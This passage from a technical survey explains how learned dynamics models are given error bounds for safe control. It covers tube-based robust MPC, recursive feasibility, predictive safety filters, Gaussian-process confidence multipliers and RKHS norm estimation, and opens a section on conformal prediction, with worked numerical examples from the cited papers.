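For L = 0.9, the radius never exceeds 0.1, however long the plan. For L = 1.5, the tube is too wide by step 10 for a corridor with a metre of room on each side. A better model helps little in that case, because dividing ε by ten also divides the radius by ten, but the radius grows back in under six more steps.

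Unlike the margin on expected cost, ε has to cover the noise as well as the model error, because a single gust can push the real state over the limit. If ζ = 0.001 and the state has four coordinates, the model error is at most 0.002. If the noise never moves the state by more than 0.008, then ε = 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.01, and a perfect model would only reduce it to 0.008.

Gaussian noise has no maximum, so no finite margin can cover every possible value. For a single plan of 20 steps, the designer can accept a small probability of failure. In one dimension, the noise stays within 3.5 standard deviations at all 20 steps with probability 0.99. But over months of operation the noise will eventually exceed that limit, so a guarantee for unlimited running time needs bounded noise. Koller and colleagues, and Wabersich and Zeilinger, go further and assume dynamics with no process noise.

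### Correcting errors along the way

The recursion above treats the agent as if it carried out its plan blindly. A driver who drifts to the left steers to the right, and a tube that leaves out such corrections is much too wide. The designer can include them by planning a rule in place of a fixed action:

action = a_k + K·(x_k − z_k)

K is a feedback gain, which sets how strongly the agent reacts to a deviation from the plan. For the earlier system with next state 1.1x + a, K = −0.5 lowers L from 1.1 to 0.6, and with ε = 0.01 it shrinks the tube at step 20 from 0.57 to 0.025. The corrections use up to 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125 of the motor's power, so the designer has to tighten the action limits by that amount too.

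L also depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose that at each step the position error becomes 0.9 times its old value plus the velocity error, while the velocity error shrinks to 0.9 times its old value. Both errors eventually shrink to zero. But a velocity error of 1 with no position error becomes a position error of 1 and a velocity error of 0.9, so the straight-line distance grows from 1 to 1.35. For the worst combination of errors, it grows by a factor of 1.53. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) points out that Lipschitz-based tubes often grow exponentially for this reason, even when the system is linear and stable. If the designer multiplies velocity errors by 20 before computing the distance, the factor drops to 0.93, but any disturbance to the velocity also counts 20 times as much.

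Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, combine feedback with a suitable distance. They assume that for some feedback rule and some distance (technically, an incremental Lyapunov function), any two nearby trajectories of the model approach each other by a factor ρ < 1 at every step. If s_k is the size of the tube in this distance and w̄ bounds the new error per step, then

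s_(k+1) = ρ·s_k + w̄

and the tube never grows beyond w̄/(1 − ρ). With the ordinary distance, no feedback and ρ = L, this becomes the Lipschitz method that Limón Marruedo, Álamo and Camacho published in 2002.

Köhler and colleagues compared the two on a simulated quadrotor drone, planning ten steps of 0.3 seconds ahead. The Lipschitz constant was 1.8 and the error per step 0.15. After three steps the recursion gives a radius of 0.91, already more than the drone's tilt limit of 0.79 radians (45 degrees). To plan ten steps ahead with this tube, they would have had to assume disturbances 99 per cent smaller. With feedback and a better distance measure, ρ was 0.944, and after ten steps the tube took up at most 37 per cent of the room between the target state and any limit.

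The better tube added no computing time during flight. Köhler and colleagues computed the feedback and the distance beforehand, and with a constant bound on the disturbance, tightening the limits only changes numbers in the planning problem. An earlier method that optimises the shape of the tube during flight took about 500 times as long as planning with no tube.

When the error depends on the state, the planner has to compute the tube along with the plan, because the error varies with the route. Köhler and colleagues tested this with two of the drone's parameters uncertain by 10 per cent. Planning took about 4.5 times as long as without a tube, and the planned manoeuvres were gentler, with peak tilts and tilt commands 30 to 70 per cent lower than in the first test. A constant bound would have been far more restrictive, requiring an 85 per cent cut in either the parameter uncertainty or the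 largest permitted tilts and commands.

For a strongly nonlinear machine, there may be no single weighting of the coordinates that works at every state. A contraction metric lets the weights change from state to state. The distance between two states is then the length of the shortest path between them, measured with the local weights. If the feedback shrinks every short piece of the path at a certain rate, it shrinks the whole path at that rate, so the designer only has to check neighbouring states. Dubied and colleagues search for such a metric numerically before the machine runs. The search can fail for some systems, and their method does not apply where it does.

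### Why the planner must always have a next plan

Even a small error can put an MPC planner in a state from which no plan meets the tightened constraints. Recursive feasibility rules this out by guaranteeing that a planner with a solution now will have one at every later step.

In the method of Köhler and colleagues, each plan begins at the measured state, where the error and the margin are both zero. If the planner finds a solution, the measured state therefore meets the original constraint. The real trajectory is safe for as long as the planner keeps finding solutions.

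The standard proof constructs a new plan from the old one. Drop the first action, which the agent has already carried out, and keep the rest, with feedback to bring the state back towards the old plan. The new starting point is at most ε from where the old plan put it. (To keep the formulas short, measure ε in the distance that shrinks by ρ per step.) The feedback shrinks the gap at each step, so the state at step k of the new plan is at most ρ^k·ε from the state at step k + 1 of the old one. If Δ_k is the margin at step k, the old plan kept that state at margin Δ_(k+1), and the new plan needs only Δ_k. The new plan is therefore valid if

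Δ_(k+1) ≥ Δ_k + L_h·ρ^k·ε

Starting from Δ_0 = 0, the smallest margins that satisfy this are

Δ_k = L_h·ε(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(k−1))

The error recursion gives these same margins with ρ in place of L, so a margin that covers the whole prediction error also leaves just enough room for the next plan.

For example, let ε = 0.01, ρ = 0.9 and L_h = 1. The margins at steps 0 to 3 are 0, 0.010, 0.019 and 0.027. Suppose the planner puts the car 0.019 from the limit at step 2. When it plans again, that point is at step 1 and may have moved 0.009 closer to the limit, which leaves the 0.010 that step 1 requires.

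A constant margin lacks this property even if it is larger. With a margin of 0.05 at every step, if the old plan put a state exactly 0.05 from the limit at step 2, the new plan may put it only 0.041 away, which violates the tightened constraint. The planner might find another plan, but one is not guaranteed to exist.

### The end of the plan

Two problems remain. The shifted plan is one action short, and a plan that satisfies every constraint up to its last step may still lead to a crash. Suppose the car needs 1.3 metres to stop from full speed, but its plan covers only the next metre of travel. The plan can end at full speed half a metre from the wall without breaking any constraint, but by then the car can't stop in time.

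The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal safe set. From any state in this set, such as standing still at some distance from the wall, a known controller keeps the system within its limits forever. This controller also supplies the missing last action.

For the shifted plan to work, its new last state must also be in the terminal set. The terminal controller must therefore keep the state in the set even if the end of the plan moves by up to ρ^N·ε, where N is the number of steps in the plan. With ρ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and N = 20, that is only 0.0012. Köhler and colleagues note that with a long enough plan, the system can even pass through regions where the model is very inaccurate, provided it does so early, because the effect decays before the end of the plan. The terminal set must also respect the full margin at step N. In the quadrotor example, the tube took up 0.37 of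 the available room and left 0.63 for the terminal set.

The designer must know a terminal controller before learning starts, so requiring a terminal set is another way of requiring a safe initial policy. Dubied and colleagues need only a resting state at which the tube stops growing while still within the limits. For a simulated pendulum, Koller and colleagues used a region around the upright position and a controller that keeps the pendulum there. They computed that controller from the true dynamics, which the designer of a real machine would not have.

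### Ellipsoids around a Gaussian process

Koller and colleagues build their tube from ellipsoids, which can be long in one direction and narrow in another. A car's position may be uncertain by a metre along the road but by only a few centimetres across it, and a ball would have to be a metre wide in both directions. For a flat limit n·x ≤ q, an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q leads to the tightened constraint

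n·p + √(nᵀQn) ≤ q

The square root is the distance the ellipsoid extends from its centre towards the limit, so uncertainty along the road adds nothing to the margin at the roadside barrier.

Their Gaussian process (GP) learns only the error in a known prior model. To predict one step ahead, they approximate the prior model by a straight-line (linear) function around the centre of the ellipsoid, since a linear function maps an ellipsoid to another ellipsoid. Then they enlarge the result to cover the errors. In one dimension, with r_k for the half-width of the tube, this comes to

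r_(k+1) = A·r_k + b + L_g·r_k + ½·L_2·r_k²

where A is the factor by which the linearised prior model, with feedback, stretches the tube, and b is the half-width of the GP's confidence interval at the centre. The term with L_g, the Lipschitz constant of the prior model's error, is there because the real state may not be at the centre. The last term covers the curvature of the prior model, and L_2 is the Lipschitz constant of its slope.

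The squared term can make the tube grow without bound. Let A = 0.6, L_g = 0.2 and L_2 = 1. If b = 0.01, the half-width levels off at 0.059. If b = 0.03, it never levels off, because beyond a certain size the tube's width adds more error per step than the feedback removes. The threshold in this example is b = 0.02. In several dimensions, the method introduces further slack because it encloses the box of errors in an ellipsoid, adds that ellipsoid to the first one, and encloses the sum in a third.

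When Dubied and colleagues applied this construction to a simulated quadrotor near the ground, the tube grew so fast that the computation broke down after about one second of predicted flight, while the tube from their own method stayed bounded. Growth also limited the useful plan length in Koller and colleagues' pendulum experiment, where exploration worked best with four-step plans because at five steps the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit in the terminal set.

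They do not prove recursive feasibility. One obstacle is that their safe controller is allowed to let the state leave the terminal set as long as it satisfies the constraints, so the shifted plan need not end in that set. Instead, if the algorithm finds no new plan, the agent continues with the last valid one, including its feedback, and switches to the safe controller at the end. The old tube still contains the real trajectory, because the GP's error bound holds for all steps together with probability at least 1 − δ. A failed search may therefore reduce performance, but it does not endanger the system.

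### Choosing the margin first

Wabersich and Zeilinger reverse the order of the calculation. The designer first chooses how much to tighten the constraints, then uses their theorem to determine how accurate the model must be.

Their predictive safety filter sits between a machine and any policy, including one designed without safety in mind. When the policy proposes an action, the filter looks for a backup plan that ends in a terminal safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds a plan that starts with the proposed action, it lets that action through unchanged. If it finds no plan of full length, it looks for one that is a step shorter, then two steps shorter, and so on until the system reaches the terminal set. The shifted old plan always solves the shorter problem, so the filter, unlike the method of Köhler and colleagues, doesn't need the terminal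 controller to extend it.

The filter scales every limit to 1 and lowers it to 1 − m_i at step i of the plan, where

m_i = τ(1 + r + … + r^(i−1))

The designer chooses τ, and r < 1 is again the factor by which some feedback controller could shrink deviations from a plan. The machine never runs this controller, which is used in the proof only to show that a valid plan exists. The filter can then find that plan or a better one by optimisation. Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid carrying errors forward with a Lipschitz constant because, they say, the resulting uncertainty estimates can be prohibitively large.

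The theorem states that for every τ > 0 there is an admissible model error ê > 0. If the error stays below ê with the required probability, and the filter has a solution at the start, then the system is safe at all times with that probability. The proof gives ê as the smallest of several expressions. The one for the limits on the state is

τ / (a·√(c_u/c_l))

where a converts a distance in the state into a fraction of the limit, and √(c_u/c_l) is the ratio between the heaviest and lightest weights in the distance that the feedback shrinks. A lopsided distance is therefore expensive. For the one that Köhler and colleagues computed for their quadrotor, the ratio is about 38, so the admissible error would be 38 times smaller than with equal weights.

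A larger τ allows for a worse model but leaves less room to plan in. For a simulated pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger used τ = 0.02, r = 0.995 and 20 steps, which lowers the limits at the last step by 38 per cent. Raising τ to 0.053 would reduce those limits to zero.

The model is rarely accurate enough everywhere, so the filter also requires the plan to stay where the estimated error is small enough. It has to tighten this requirement along the plan as well, because the next plan will pass through slightly different states, where the estimated error may be larger.

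The designer may not know the constants in the formula for ê. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest drawing possible systems from the learned model, simulating the filter on each, and reducing ê until every simulation meets the tightened limits. They tuned the pendulum this way. The procedure is reasonable but gives weaker evidence than the theorem. If 300 independent simulations all succeed, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in such simulations is below about 1 per cent, but this is little evidence about a real machine unlike any of the simulated ones.

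### When the model changes between plans

The shifting argument assumes that the old plan is still valid under the model used for the new one. Updating the model with new data can make this assumption false. Suppose the GP first estimates that an unknown force is between 0.1 and 0.5 and, after more data, between 0.3 and 0.6. The new interval is narrower, but its midpoint has moved from 0.3 to 0.45 and it includes values above 0.5, so the old plan may no longer be safe. According to Dubied and colleagues, earlier GP-based planners either could not guarantee recursive feasibility with such updates or had to check feasibility before accepting each one.

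The solution is to keep the old GPs, so that new data never invalidates a plan the agent already had. If, with high probability, all the intervals contain the force at once, then so does their overlap, which is 0.3 to 0.5 here. The planner may also predict with any linear combination of the old and new midpoints. If it keeps the old prediction of 0.3, the error is still at most 0.2, so the old plan remains valid. If it switches to 0.45, the error bound falls to 0.15.

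Their tube combines a contraction metric with the GP's error bound. In continuous time its size s follows

ds/dt = −(λ − L_G)·s + b(z) + E

where λ is the rate per second at which the feedback shrinks distances, b(z) is the GP's error bound at the predicted state and E is the largest disturbance, all in the units of the metric. L_G bounds how fast the unknown force can change between the predicted state and the real one. If b stays constant, the tube levels off at (b + E)/(λ − L_G). With λ = 0.5, this is 2(b + E) for a force that doesn't vary with the state, 5(b + E) for L_G = 0.3 and 20(b + E) for L_G = 0.45. At L_G = 0.5 or above, the tube grows for as long as the plan lasts.

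Dubied and colleagues prove recursive feasibility and joint safety over unlimited time, both with probability at least 1 − δ, for systems with bounded disturbances.

### Who supplies L?

The recursion e_(k+1) ≤ L·e_k + ε uses the Lipschitz constant of the model, which the designer can compute. But it measures the model error at the real state, so it needs a bound such as ζ that holds everywhere the real state might be. A GP's error bound varies from place to place, and during planning the agent can evaluate it only at predicted states. To use it there, the designer has to compare the two next states with f*(z_k, a_k) instead of f(x_k, a_k):

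e_(k+1) ≤ |f*(x_k, a_k) − f*(z_k, a_k)| + |f*(z_k, a_k) + w_k − f(z_k, a_k)|

The first term now involves the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, which is unknown. The constants L_g and L_G appear in the two GP methods for the same reason.

An obvious way to estimate it is to take the steepest slope between any two data points. Without measurement noise, this estimate can never be too high and is usually too low, because the function may be steeper somewhere between the points. For g(x) = x² between 0 and 5, L is 10, but data at the whole numbers give a steepest slope of 9, between 4 and 5. (Noise can push the estimate up as well, especially when two points are close together.)

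Small underestimates of L matter because they compound. With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, a true L of 1.1 requires a margin of 0.57. If the designer estimates L as 1.05, the margin is only 0.33 and doesn't cover the error. Adding 10 per cent to the estimate gives L = 1.155 and a margin of 1.09, nearly twice what is necessary. This is safe here only because the true L is within 10 per cent of the estimate, which the designer can't confirm from the data.

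A bound on the curvature makes the estimate rigorous. The slope of x² must equal 9 somewhere between x = 4 and x = 5. If the designer knows that the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of x, they can conclude that it never exceeds 11 in that interval. However, the designer now needs to know a bound on the curvature in advance instead of a bound on the slope.

GP methods can obtain L from the bound B on the RKHS norm. For the common squared-exponential kernel with amplitude α and length scale r, every function whose norm is at most B satisfies

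L ≤ B·α/r

With B = 2, α = 0.1 and r = 0.5, L is at most 0.4. This adds no new assumption, since the GP's error bound already relies on B, but B is as hard to know as L. Dubied and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to obtain rigorous bounds on B that aren't overly cautious, and that in practice one can estimate a lower bound from data and add a margin. This approach has the same weakness as estimating L from slopes.

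Koller and colleagues offer a second version of their tube that avoids having to guess L, the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function. It linearises the GP's mean prediction as well as the prior model, and uses only the Lipschitz constants of the prior model's slope, the GP's slope and the GP's standard deviation. The designer has formulas for these three functions and can bound their Lipschitz constants by numerical search. This version still relies on the GP's error bound, which must hold throughout each ellipsoid.

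Physical knowledge can also help determine how fast errors grow in the worst case. In the quadrotor example with uncertain parameters, Köhler and colleagues could compute this because they knew the equations of motion and assumed the two parameters were within 10 per cent of their nominal values. This requires the equations to have the right form. When a drone flies near the ground, air pushed back up by the surface also exerts a force on it, and if the equations leave this force out, no choice of the two parameters will account for it.

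Dubied and colleagues added such a force to their simulated drone and treated it as unknown. Their theory assumes a known bound on the force's slope, and for the simulation they computed that bound from the true force. They also set the factor that scales the GP's standard deviation to 3 instead of deriving it from B. The simulation therefore shows how the method performs with the right constants, but not whether a designer could have found them.

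## How can a Gaussian process bound the model error everywhere at once?

The margin on expected cost and the tube around a trajectory both start from a bound on the model error. This bound has to hold for whichever policy the agent selects, and, as with the robot car, the search tends to select policies whose danger the model underestimates.

Suppose a designer has 100 fast but unsafe policies, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking safe in the learned model. If those chances are independent, at least one policy looks safe with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent, and the optimiser will probably choose one that does. But one model predicts the outcomes of all 100 policies, so the errors are related and the probability may be much lower, though the designer seldom knows how they are related.

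One remedy is to make each test stricter. With 100 policies, allowing each a failure probability of 0.05 per cent keeps the total at or below 5 per cent, and widens a normal interval from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard deviations. This doesn't work for a neural network policy with continuous weights, because there are infinitely many possible policies. A bound on the model error at every state and action covers them all. *ACTSAFE* accordingly calls a model well calibrated only if its intervals contain the true dynamics for every state and action, in every coordinate and after every episode, all with one overall probability.

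### Predictions with a standard deviation

Gaussian process (GP) regression starts from a prior guess about the unknown function and a kernel, which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. Write u for a state and action together. The squared-exponential kernel, a common choice, is

k(u, u′) = α² · exp(−|u − u′|² / (2r²))

where α is the amplitude and r the length scale. Values at inputs much closer than r are almost equal, and values at inputs several r apart are almost unrelated.

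The designer usually fits a separate GP to each coordinate of the next state. Let y be the list of differences between the measured next states and the prior guess, G the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and k(u) the list of kernel values between u and the measured inputs. The mean prediction μ and the standard deviation σ are

μ(u) = prior guess + k(u)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(u) = k(u, u) − k(u)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹k(u)

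where I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance that the designer assumes, normally σ_w².

For example, let α = r = 1 and λ = 0.01, and suppose the only measurement, at u = 0, is 0.5 above the prior guess. The GP then predicts 0.495 above the guess at u = 0, with σ = 0.10, and 0.30 above it at u = 1, with σ = 0.80. At u = 3 the prediction is almost equal to the prior guess, with σ = 1.0.

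The formula for σ uses the locations of the data but not the measured values y. Unless the designer refits the kernel, a measurement of 5 instead of 0.5 would give the same standard deviations, although it would suggest that something was wrong with the prior.

If the function is a random draw from the GP, the interval μ ± 1.96σ contains its value at one given input with probability 0.95. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), this isn't enough, because the interval holds at only one input at a time and because a real machine has one fixed f*, which was not drawn from a GP.

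### One multiplier for every state and action

The bound that Vignola and colleagues use deals with both problems. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f*(u) − μ(u)| ≤ β · σ(u)

in every coordinate, for every u and after every episode, where

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d_x/δ)))

B is the assumed limit on the RKHS norm of the gap between f* and the prior guess. This norm is larger for functions that vary more abruptly on the scale of r. With α = r = 1, any function that goes from 1 to −1 has a norm of at least 2.3 if the change happens over a distance of 1, and at least 20 if it happens over a distance of 0.1.

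γ is here the maximum information gain (and no longer the discount factor). It measures how much N measurements could reduce the uncertainty about the function if the agent placed them as informatively as possible:

γ = the largest value of ½ · ln det(I + G/σ_w²) over all choices of N inputs

For α = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, γ is 2.3 after one measurement. It rises to only 4.6 after 100 measurements at the same input, but to 23 after ten measurements at inputs far apart. So γ roughly reflects how many unrelated values the agent could learn, and it is larger for short length scales and for problems with many inputs.

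With B = 1, γ = 20, d_x = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is 1 + √(2 × 25.4), or about 8.1. This makes the interval about four times as wide as the usual 95% interval, which uses 1.96 standard deviations. At an input where the agent can only repeat the same measurement, σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repetitions, so matching the usual interval's width would take about 17 times as many.

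Lowering δ to 0.001 raises β only to 8.7. Doubling γ raises it to 10.5, and setting B to 10 raises it to 17.1. A cautious guess at B therefore increases β much more than a smaller δ does.

The largest value of β·σ over all states and actions can serve as ζ in the formulas for Δ. But where the agent has no data, σ stays near α, so this bound is no better than before learning. Methods that let the error bound vary with the state can use a tighter bound where σ is small. As data accumulate there, σ falls while β rises. For the squared-exponential kernel, *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) quotes a growth rate for γ that is only a power of ln N, so the interval can still shrink.

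### Why the agent may choose its own data

Textbook confidence intervals often assume measurement points chosen in advance. A learning agent uses earlier data to choose where to go, so its inputs depend on past noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved the bound for this case.

The error at u has two parts. The first is the error that the regression would make with noise-free measurements, which is at most B·σ(u). The second is the effect of the noise, which is at most σ(u)·S, where S measures the accumulated noise in all the data. S does not depend on u, so if S is small, the bound holds at every u, and there is no need to add up failure probabilities over infinitely many states.

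We can bound S by imagining a gambler who bets on the noise. We assume that the noise has standard deviation 1 and that λ = 1. Before each measurement, the gambler sees the input and all earlier results and chooses a stake g. The noise w then multiplies the gambler's wealth by exp(g·w − ½g²). For Gaussian noise, this factor has mean 1 whatever the stake, so a gambler who starts with 1 still has an expected wealth of 1 after any number of bets. This holds however the agent chose the inputs, as long as it chose each one before the noise in that measurement occurred.

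Now average over many gamblers, each of whom takes the stakes from a different function drawn from the GP. Their average wealth works out as

exp(½S²) / √det(I + G)

By Markov's inequality, this exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise,

S² ≤ ln det(I + G) + 2 · ln(1/δ) ≤ 2γ + 2 · ln(1/δ)

which is where the information gain in β comes from. Dividing δ among the d_x coordinates gives ln(d_x/δ), and the extra 1 comes from a technical step that allows repeated inputs. The gamblers may also stop whenever they like without raising their expected wealth. Applying the argument at the first moment when the bound fails shows that it holds for all episodes together, so the designer doesn't need a new δ for each one.

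The wealth argument no longer applies if a program deletes measurements that look like outliers, because the program is then selecting data after seeing the noise. The designer also has to fix the kernel beforehand, because the gamblers' functions come from it.

### Why data cannot reveal B

Given a finite set of measurements, one can compute the smallest norm of any function that passes through them. The true norm can't be lower than this, but it can be much higher, because f* may change abruptly between the measured points. For example, the robot car's data from the clean floor fit a smooth function with a small norm, but they include no measurements from the dusty patch.

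Much of the research on this problem comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same GP bound to tune a controller's settings on the real machine while avoiding unsafe ones. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable B from the prior knowledge they usually have. In their numerical experiments, too small a B led to significant safety violations.

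Several groups try to estimate B anyway. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate random functions that agree with the data up to noise, and sort them by norm. Their theorem implies, for instance, that the second largest of 64 such norms exceeds the true norm with probability at least 0.9, at a confidence level of 99 per cent. They use this result to prove that the whole algorithm is safe. But the theorem assumes that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The designer sets the range of the random coefficients, and a narrower range produces smaller norms, so an unjustified choice of range can be as harmful as an unjustified B. An earlier method, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), also estimates separate norms for different regions, which avoids applying everywhere the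 value needed for the roughest region.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm from how its computed value rises as the measurements get denser. For certain kernels and sufficiently smooth functions, theory gives the form of this curve, so they fit it to the computed norms and extrapolate to infinitely dense data. A second algorithm estimates an upper bound by adding up the remaining increases. For the function sin(2πx) and one of their kernels, the true norm was 21.19 and the two estimates were 21.19 and 21.29. In 15 of the 16 test cases with a known finite norm, the second estimate was at or above the true value, and in the other it was 0.00007 too low.

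These results don't yet help an agent that is learning how a machine moves. The method needs noise-free values on a dense grid, so it suits a function that a computer can evaluate at will, such as an existing controller that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation. The two-dimensional tests used up to 81 points along each axis. At that density, a grid for a machine with four state coordinates and two actions would have about 280 billion points, many of them in states that the agent must avoid. The theory also excludes the squared-exponential kernel, and Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms remain partly heuristic with finitely many points.

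Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe prefer to avoid B. If the agent has measured a function at u′ and the noise never exceeds a known value, then the function at u differs from that measurement by at most L·|u − u′| plus that value. Their algorithm relies only on this bound for safety. It uses the GP to choose informative experiments, so a poor β can waste experiments but can't make them unsafe. Data can't supply a guaranteed value for L either, but L at least has a physical meaning that an engineer can argue about.

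### When the kernel comes from the same data

The norm is defined relative to a kernel, so a value of B has no meaning until the designer has chosen α and r. Most people fit them by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the GP assigns to the observed data. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that this search can end in a local optimum and that its result can depend on the starting point. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, note that long and short length scales may fit scarce data about equally well. The best fit may then have too long a length scale, which makes σ grow too slowly away from the data.

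Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, tested both kinds of mistake on 50 random functions, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the GP used 0.2, the interval contained the whole function every time. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the GP used 0.5, 2 of the 50 functions left the interval in more than a fraction δ of the data sets at δ = 0.1, and 13 did at δ = 0.0001. Reducing δ a thousandfold widened the interval by only about 20 per cent, far too little to make up for the wrong kernel.

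They also state that the theorem holds unchanged whenever the GP's length scale is too short. This is slightly overstated, because the same function generally has a larger norm under a shorter length scale. Going from 0.5 to 0.2 can multiply the norm by up to √2.5, or about 1.6, for each input dimension, so with six inputs the factor can reach 15.6. A length scale that is too short is therefore safe only if the designer raises B accordingly.

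If the true function lies outside the space of functions that the kernel can represent with a finite norm, no B is large enough. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) notes that the standard confidence bounds are then no longer valid. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe prove a replacement bound that holds when the values of the true and assumed kernels differ by at most a known amount. Their bound contained every function in the experiment that had gone wrong, but the average interval was about 95 wide, which is too wide to be useful for functions whose values could not exceed 2 in absolute value.

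Capone and colleagues put a Bayesian prior on the length scales and find a range that contains the true ones with a stated probability given the data. They calculate σ with the shortest length scales in that range, and their theorem then uses a larger multiplier to bound the error at all inputs. The guarantee is about functions drawn from the prior, so it holds on average over possible machines and may fail for one that the prior makes unlikely. Assuming that the function is drawn from a GP also conflicts with the theorem that uses B, because such a function usually has an infinite norm under that GP's own kernel, as Scampicchio and colleagues explain.

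On a data set with 21 inputs and 850 training points, the ordinary fitted GP missed 98 per cent of the test values and Capone and colleagues' method missed 8 per cent. With 10,000 training points, the ordinary GP still missed 97 per cent. They set β = 2 for both methods because the theorem's multiplier was too large to be practical, so these figures don't test the theorem itself. In their notation, β = 2 gives an interval of √2, or about 1.4, standard deviations on each side, and a correct Gaussian model would miss about 16 per cent of values at that width. On a set of house prices with 450 training points, their method missed 35 per cent.

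### Noise that is not Gaussian

The bound on β·σ holds for more kinds of noise than the overlap margin on expected cost does. Chowdhury and Gopalan require only that the noise be sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some standard deviation R. Noise that averages zero and never exceeds R in size is one example.

The designer has to know R, though. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* gives versions of β in which a factor R/√λ multiplies the square root. This factor is 1 when the assumed noise is right. If the real noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, β in the earlier example has to rise from 8.1 to 15.3. For a machine with σ_w = 0.1 and occasional jolts of up to 1, the designer could set R = 1, but β would then be about 72. Raising λ reduces the factor but increases σ. If the jolts are unbounded and too frequent for any sub-Gaussian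 bound, the theorem gives no interval at all.

The noise must also average to zero given everything that happened before. A gust that pushes a drone to the left for ten steps in a row violates this, because the next error is predictable after the first few steps. Collecting more data during the same gust may reduce the GP's uncertainty about a wrong prediction.

### Why many programs use β = 2

The early theory gave impractical multipliers. A bound by Srinivas and colleagues, which Chowdhury and Gopalan set out to improve, has β = √(2B² + 300γ·ln³(t/δ)) after t measurements. For B = 1, γ = 20, δ = 0.05 and t = 50, that is about 1,400. The newer formula still contains γ, which is hard to calculate, and published growth rates for γ leave out the constants a program needs. According to Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, earlier implementations of the best-known family of safe optimisation algorithms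 all replaced the theoretical multiplier with a heuristic one, usually 2.

In the four-coordinate example, the formula never yields 2, since it gives 3.3 at δ = 0.05 even with B = 0 and no information gain. A value of 2 may still be large enough for a particular machine, because the formula is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. But a designer who uses 2 can no longer claim that the GP's interval holds with probability 1 − δ, and safety theorems that rely on the interval no longer apply. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe found significant violations of such intervals even in fairly easy simulated problems.

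We can avoid the difficulty with γ because the proof needs only ln det(I + G/λ) for the data the agent actually collected, not the worst case over all possible data. A computer can evaluate this quantity. If the agent mostly repeats one route, half of it might be 8 when γ is 20, and β would fall from 8.1 to about 6.0. Dubied and colleagues base their theory on a multiplier of this kind.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe obtained multipliers between 4.2 and 5.0 in this way for functions with B = 2, and the intervals contained the true function in every simulation that used the right kernel. Their formula omits the factor 1/√λ that the 2024 paper includes. The omission matters when λ is below 1. For example, with λ equal to the true noise variance in their simulations, 0.25, the smallest multiplier would have to be at least 6.4 rather than 4.2.

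Either version is small enough for some controllers to use, so a designer who knows B and R no longer has to replace the theoretical multiplier with 2. For most machines, B is still a guess, so every interval depends on that guess even when β is computed carefully.

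## Can conformal prediction or neural network ensembles supply the error bound?

A Gaussian process (GP) bounds the model error at every state and action, but only if the designer knows B, which cannot be determined from data. Conformal prediction needs neither B nor a kernel, and it works with any dynamics model, including a neural network. However, its basic guarantee holds only for new data that resemble the data used to compute the bound. An ensemble of neural networks estimates the error at any state and action, but the estimate has no guarantee of its own.

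### Split conformal prediction

The basic method, split conformal prediction, turns past errors into a bound:

1. Train the dynamics model on one part of the data, then freeze it.
2. Run the model on n held-out cases and record the prediction error in each.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the k-th smallest error as the bound Γ. If k is larger than n, the bound is infinite.

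The proof assumes that the n recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is true, for example, if they are independent draws from one distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds Γ only if its rank is above k, so

P(new error > Γ) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ δ

With 99 held-out errors and δ = 0.05, k is 95, so the designer takes the 95th smallest error. The proof uses only the ranks of the errors, so the guarantee holds however accurate the model is and whatever the noise distribution, although an inaccurate model produces a large Γ.

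The agent observes the next state, not its mean, so the recorded errors include process noise. Γ is therefore a candidate for ε, the error per step in the tube recursion, but it is larger than necessary for constraints on expected cost, where the noise averages out. The designer can also let the model predict ten steps ahead without correction and record the error at the tenth step. This gives the width of the tube at that step directly, without a Lipschitz constant.

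### Covering a whole trajectory

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the designer wants all 20 errors to stay within their bounds with probability at least 0.95. The designer can compute a separate bound for each step, each with a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. By the union bound, the probability that any error exceeds its bound is then at most 0.05. But a finite bound with failure probability δ requires n ≥ 1/δ − 1 trajectories, which is 399 for δ = 0.0025.

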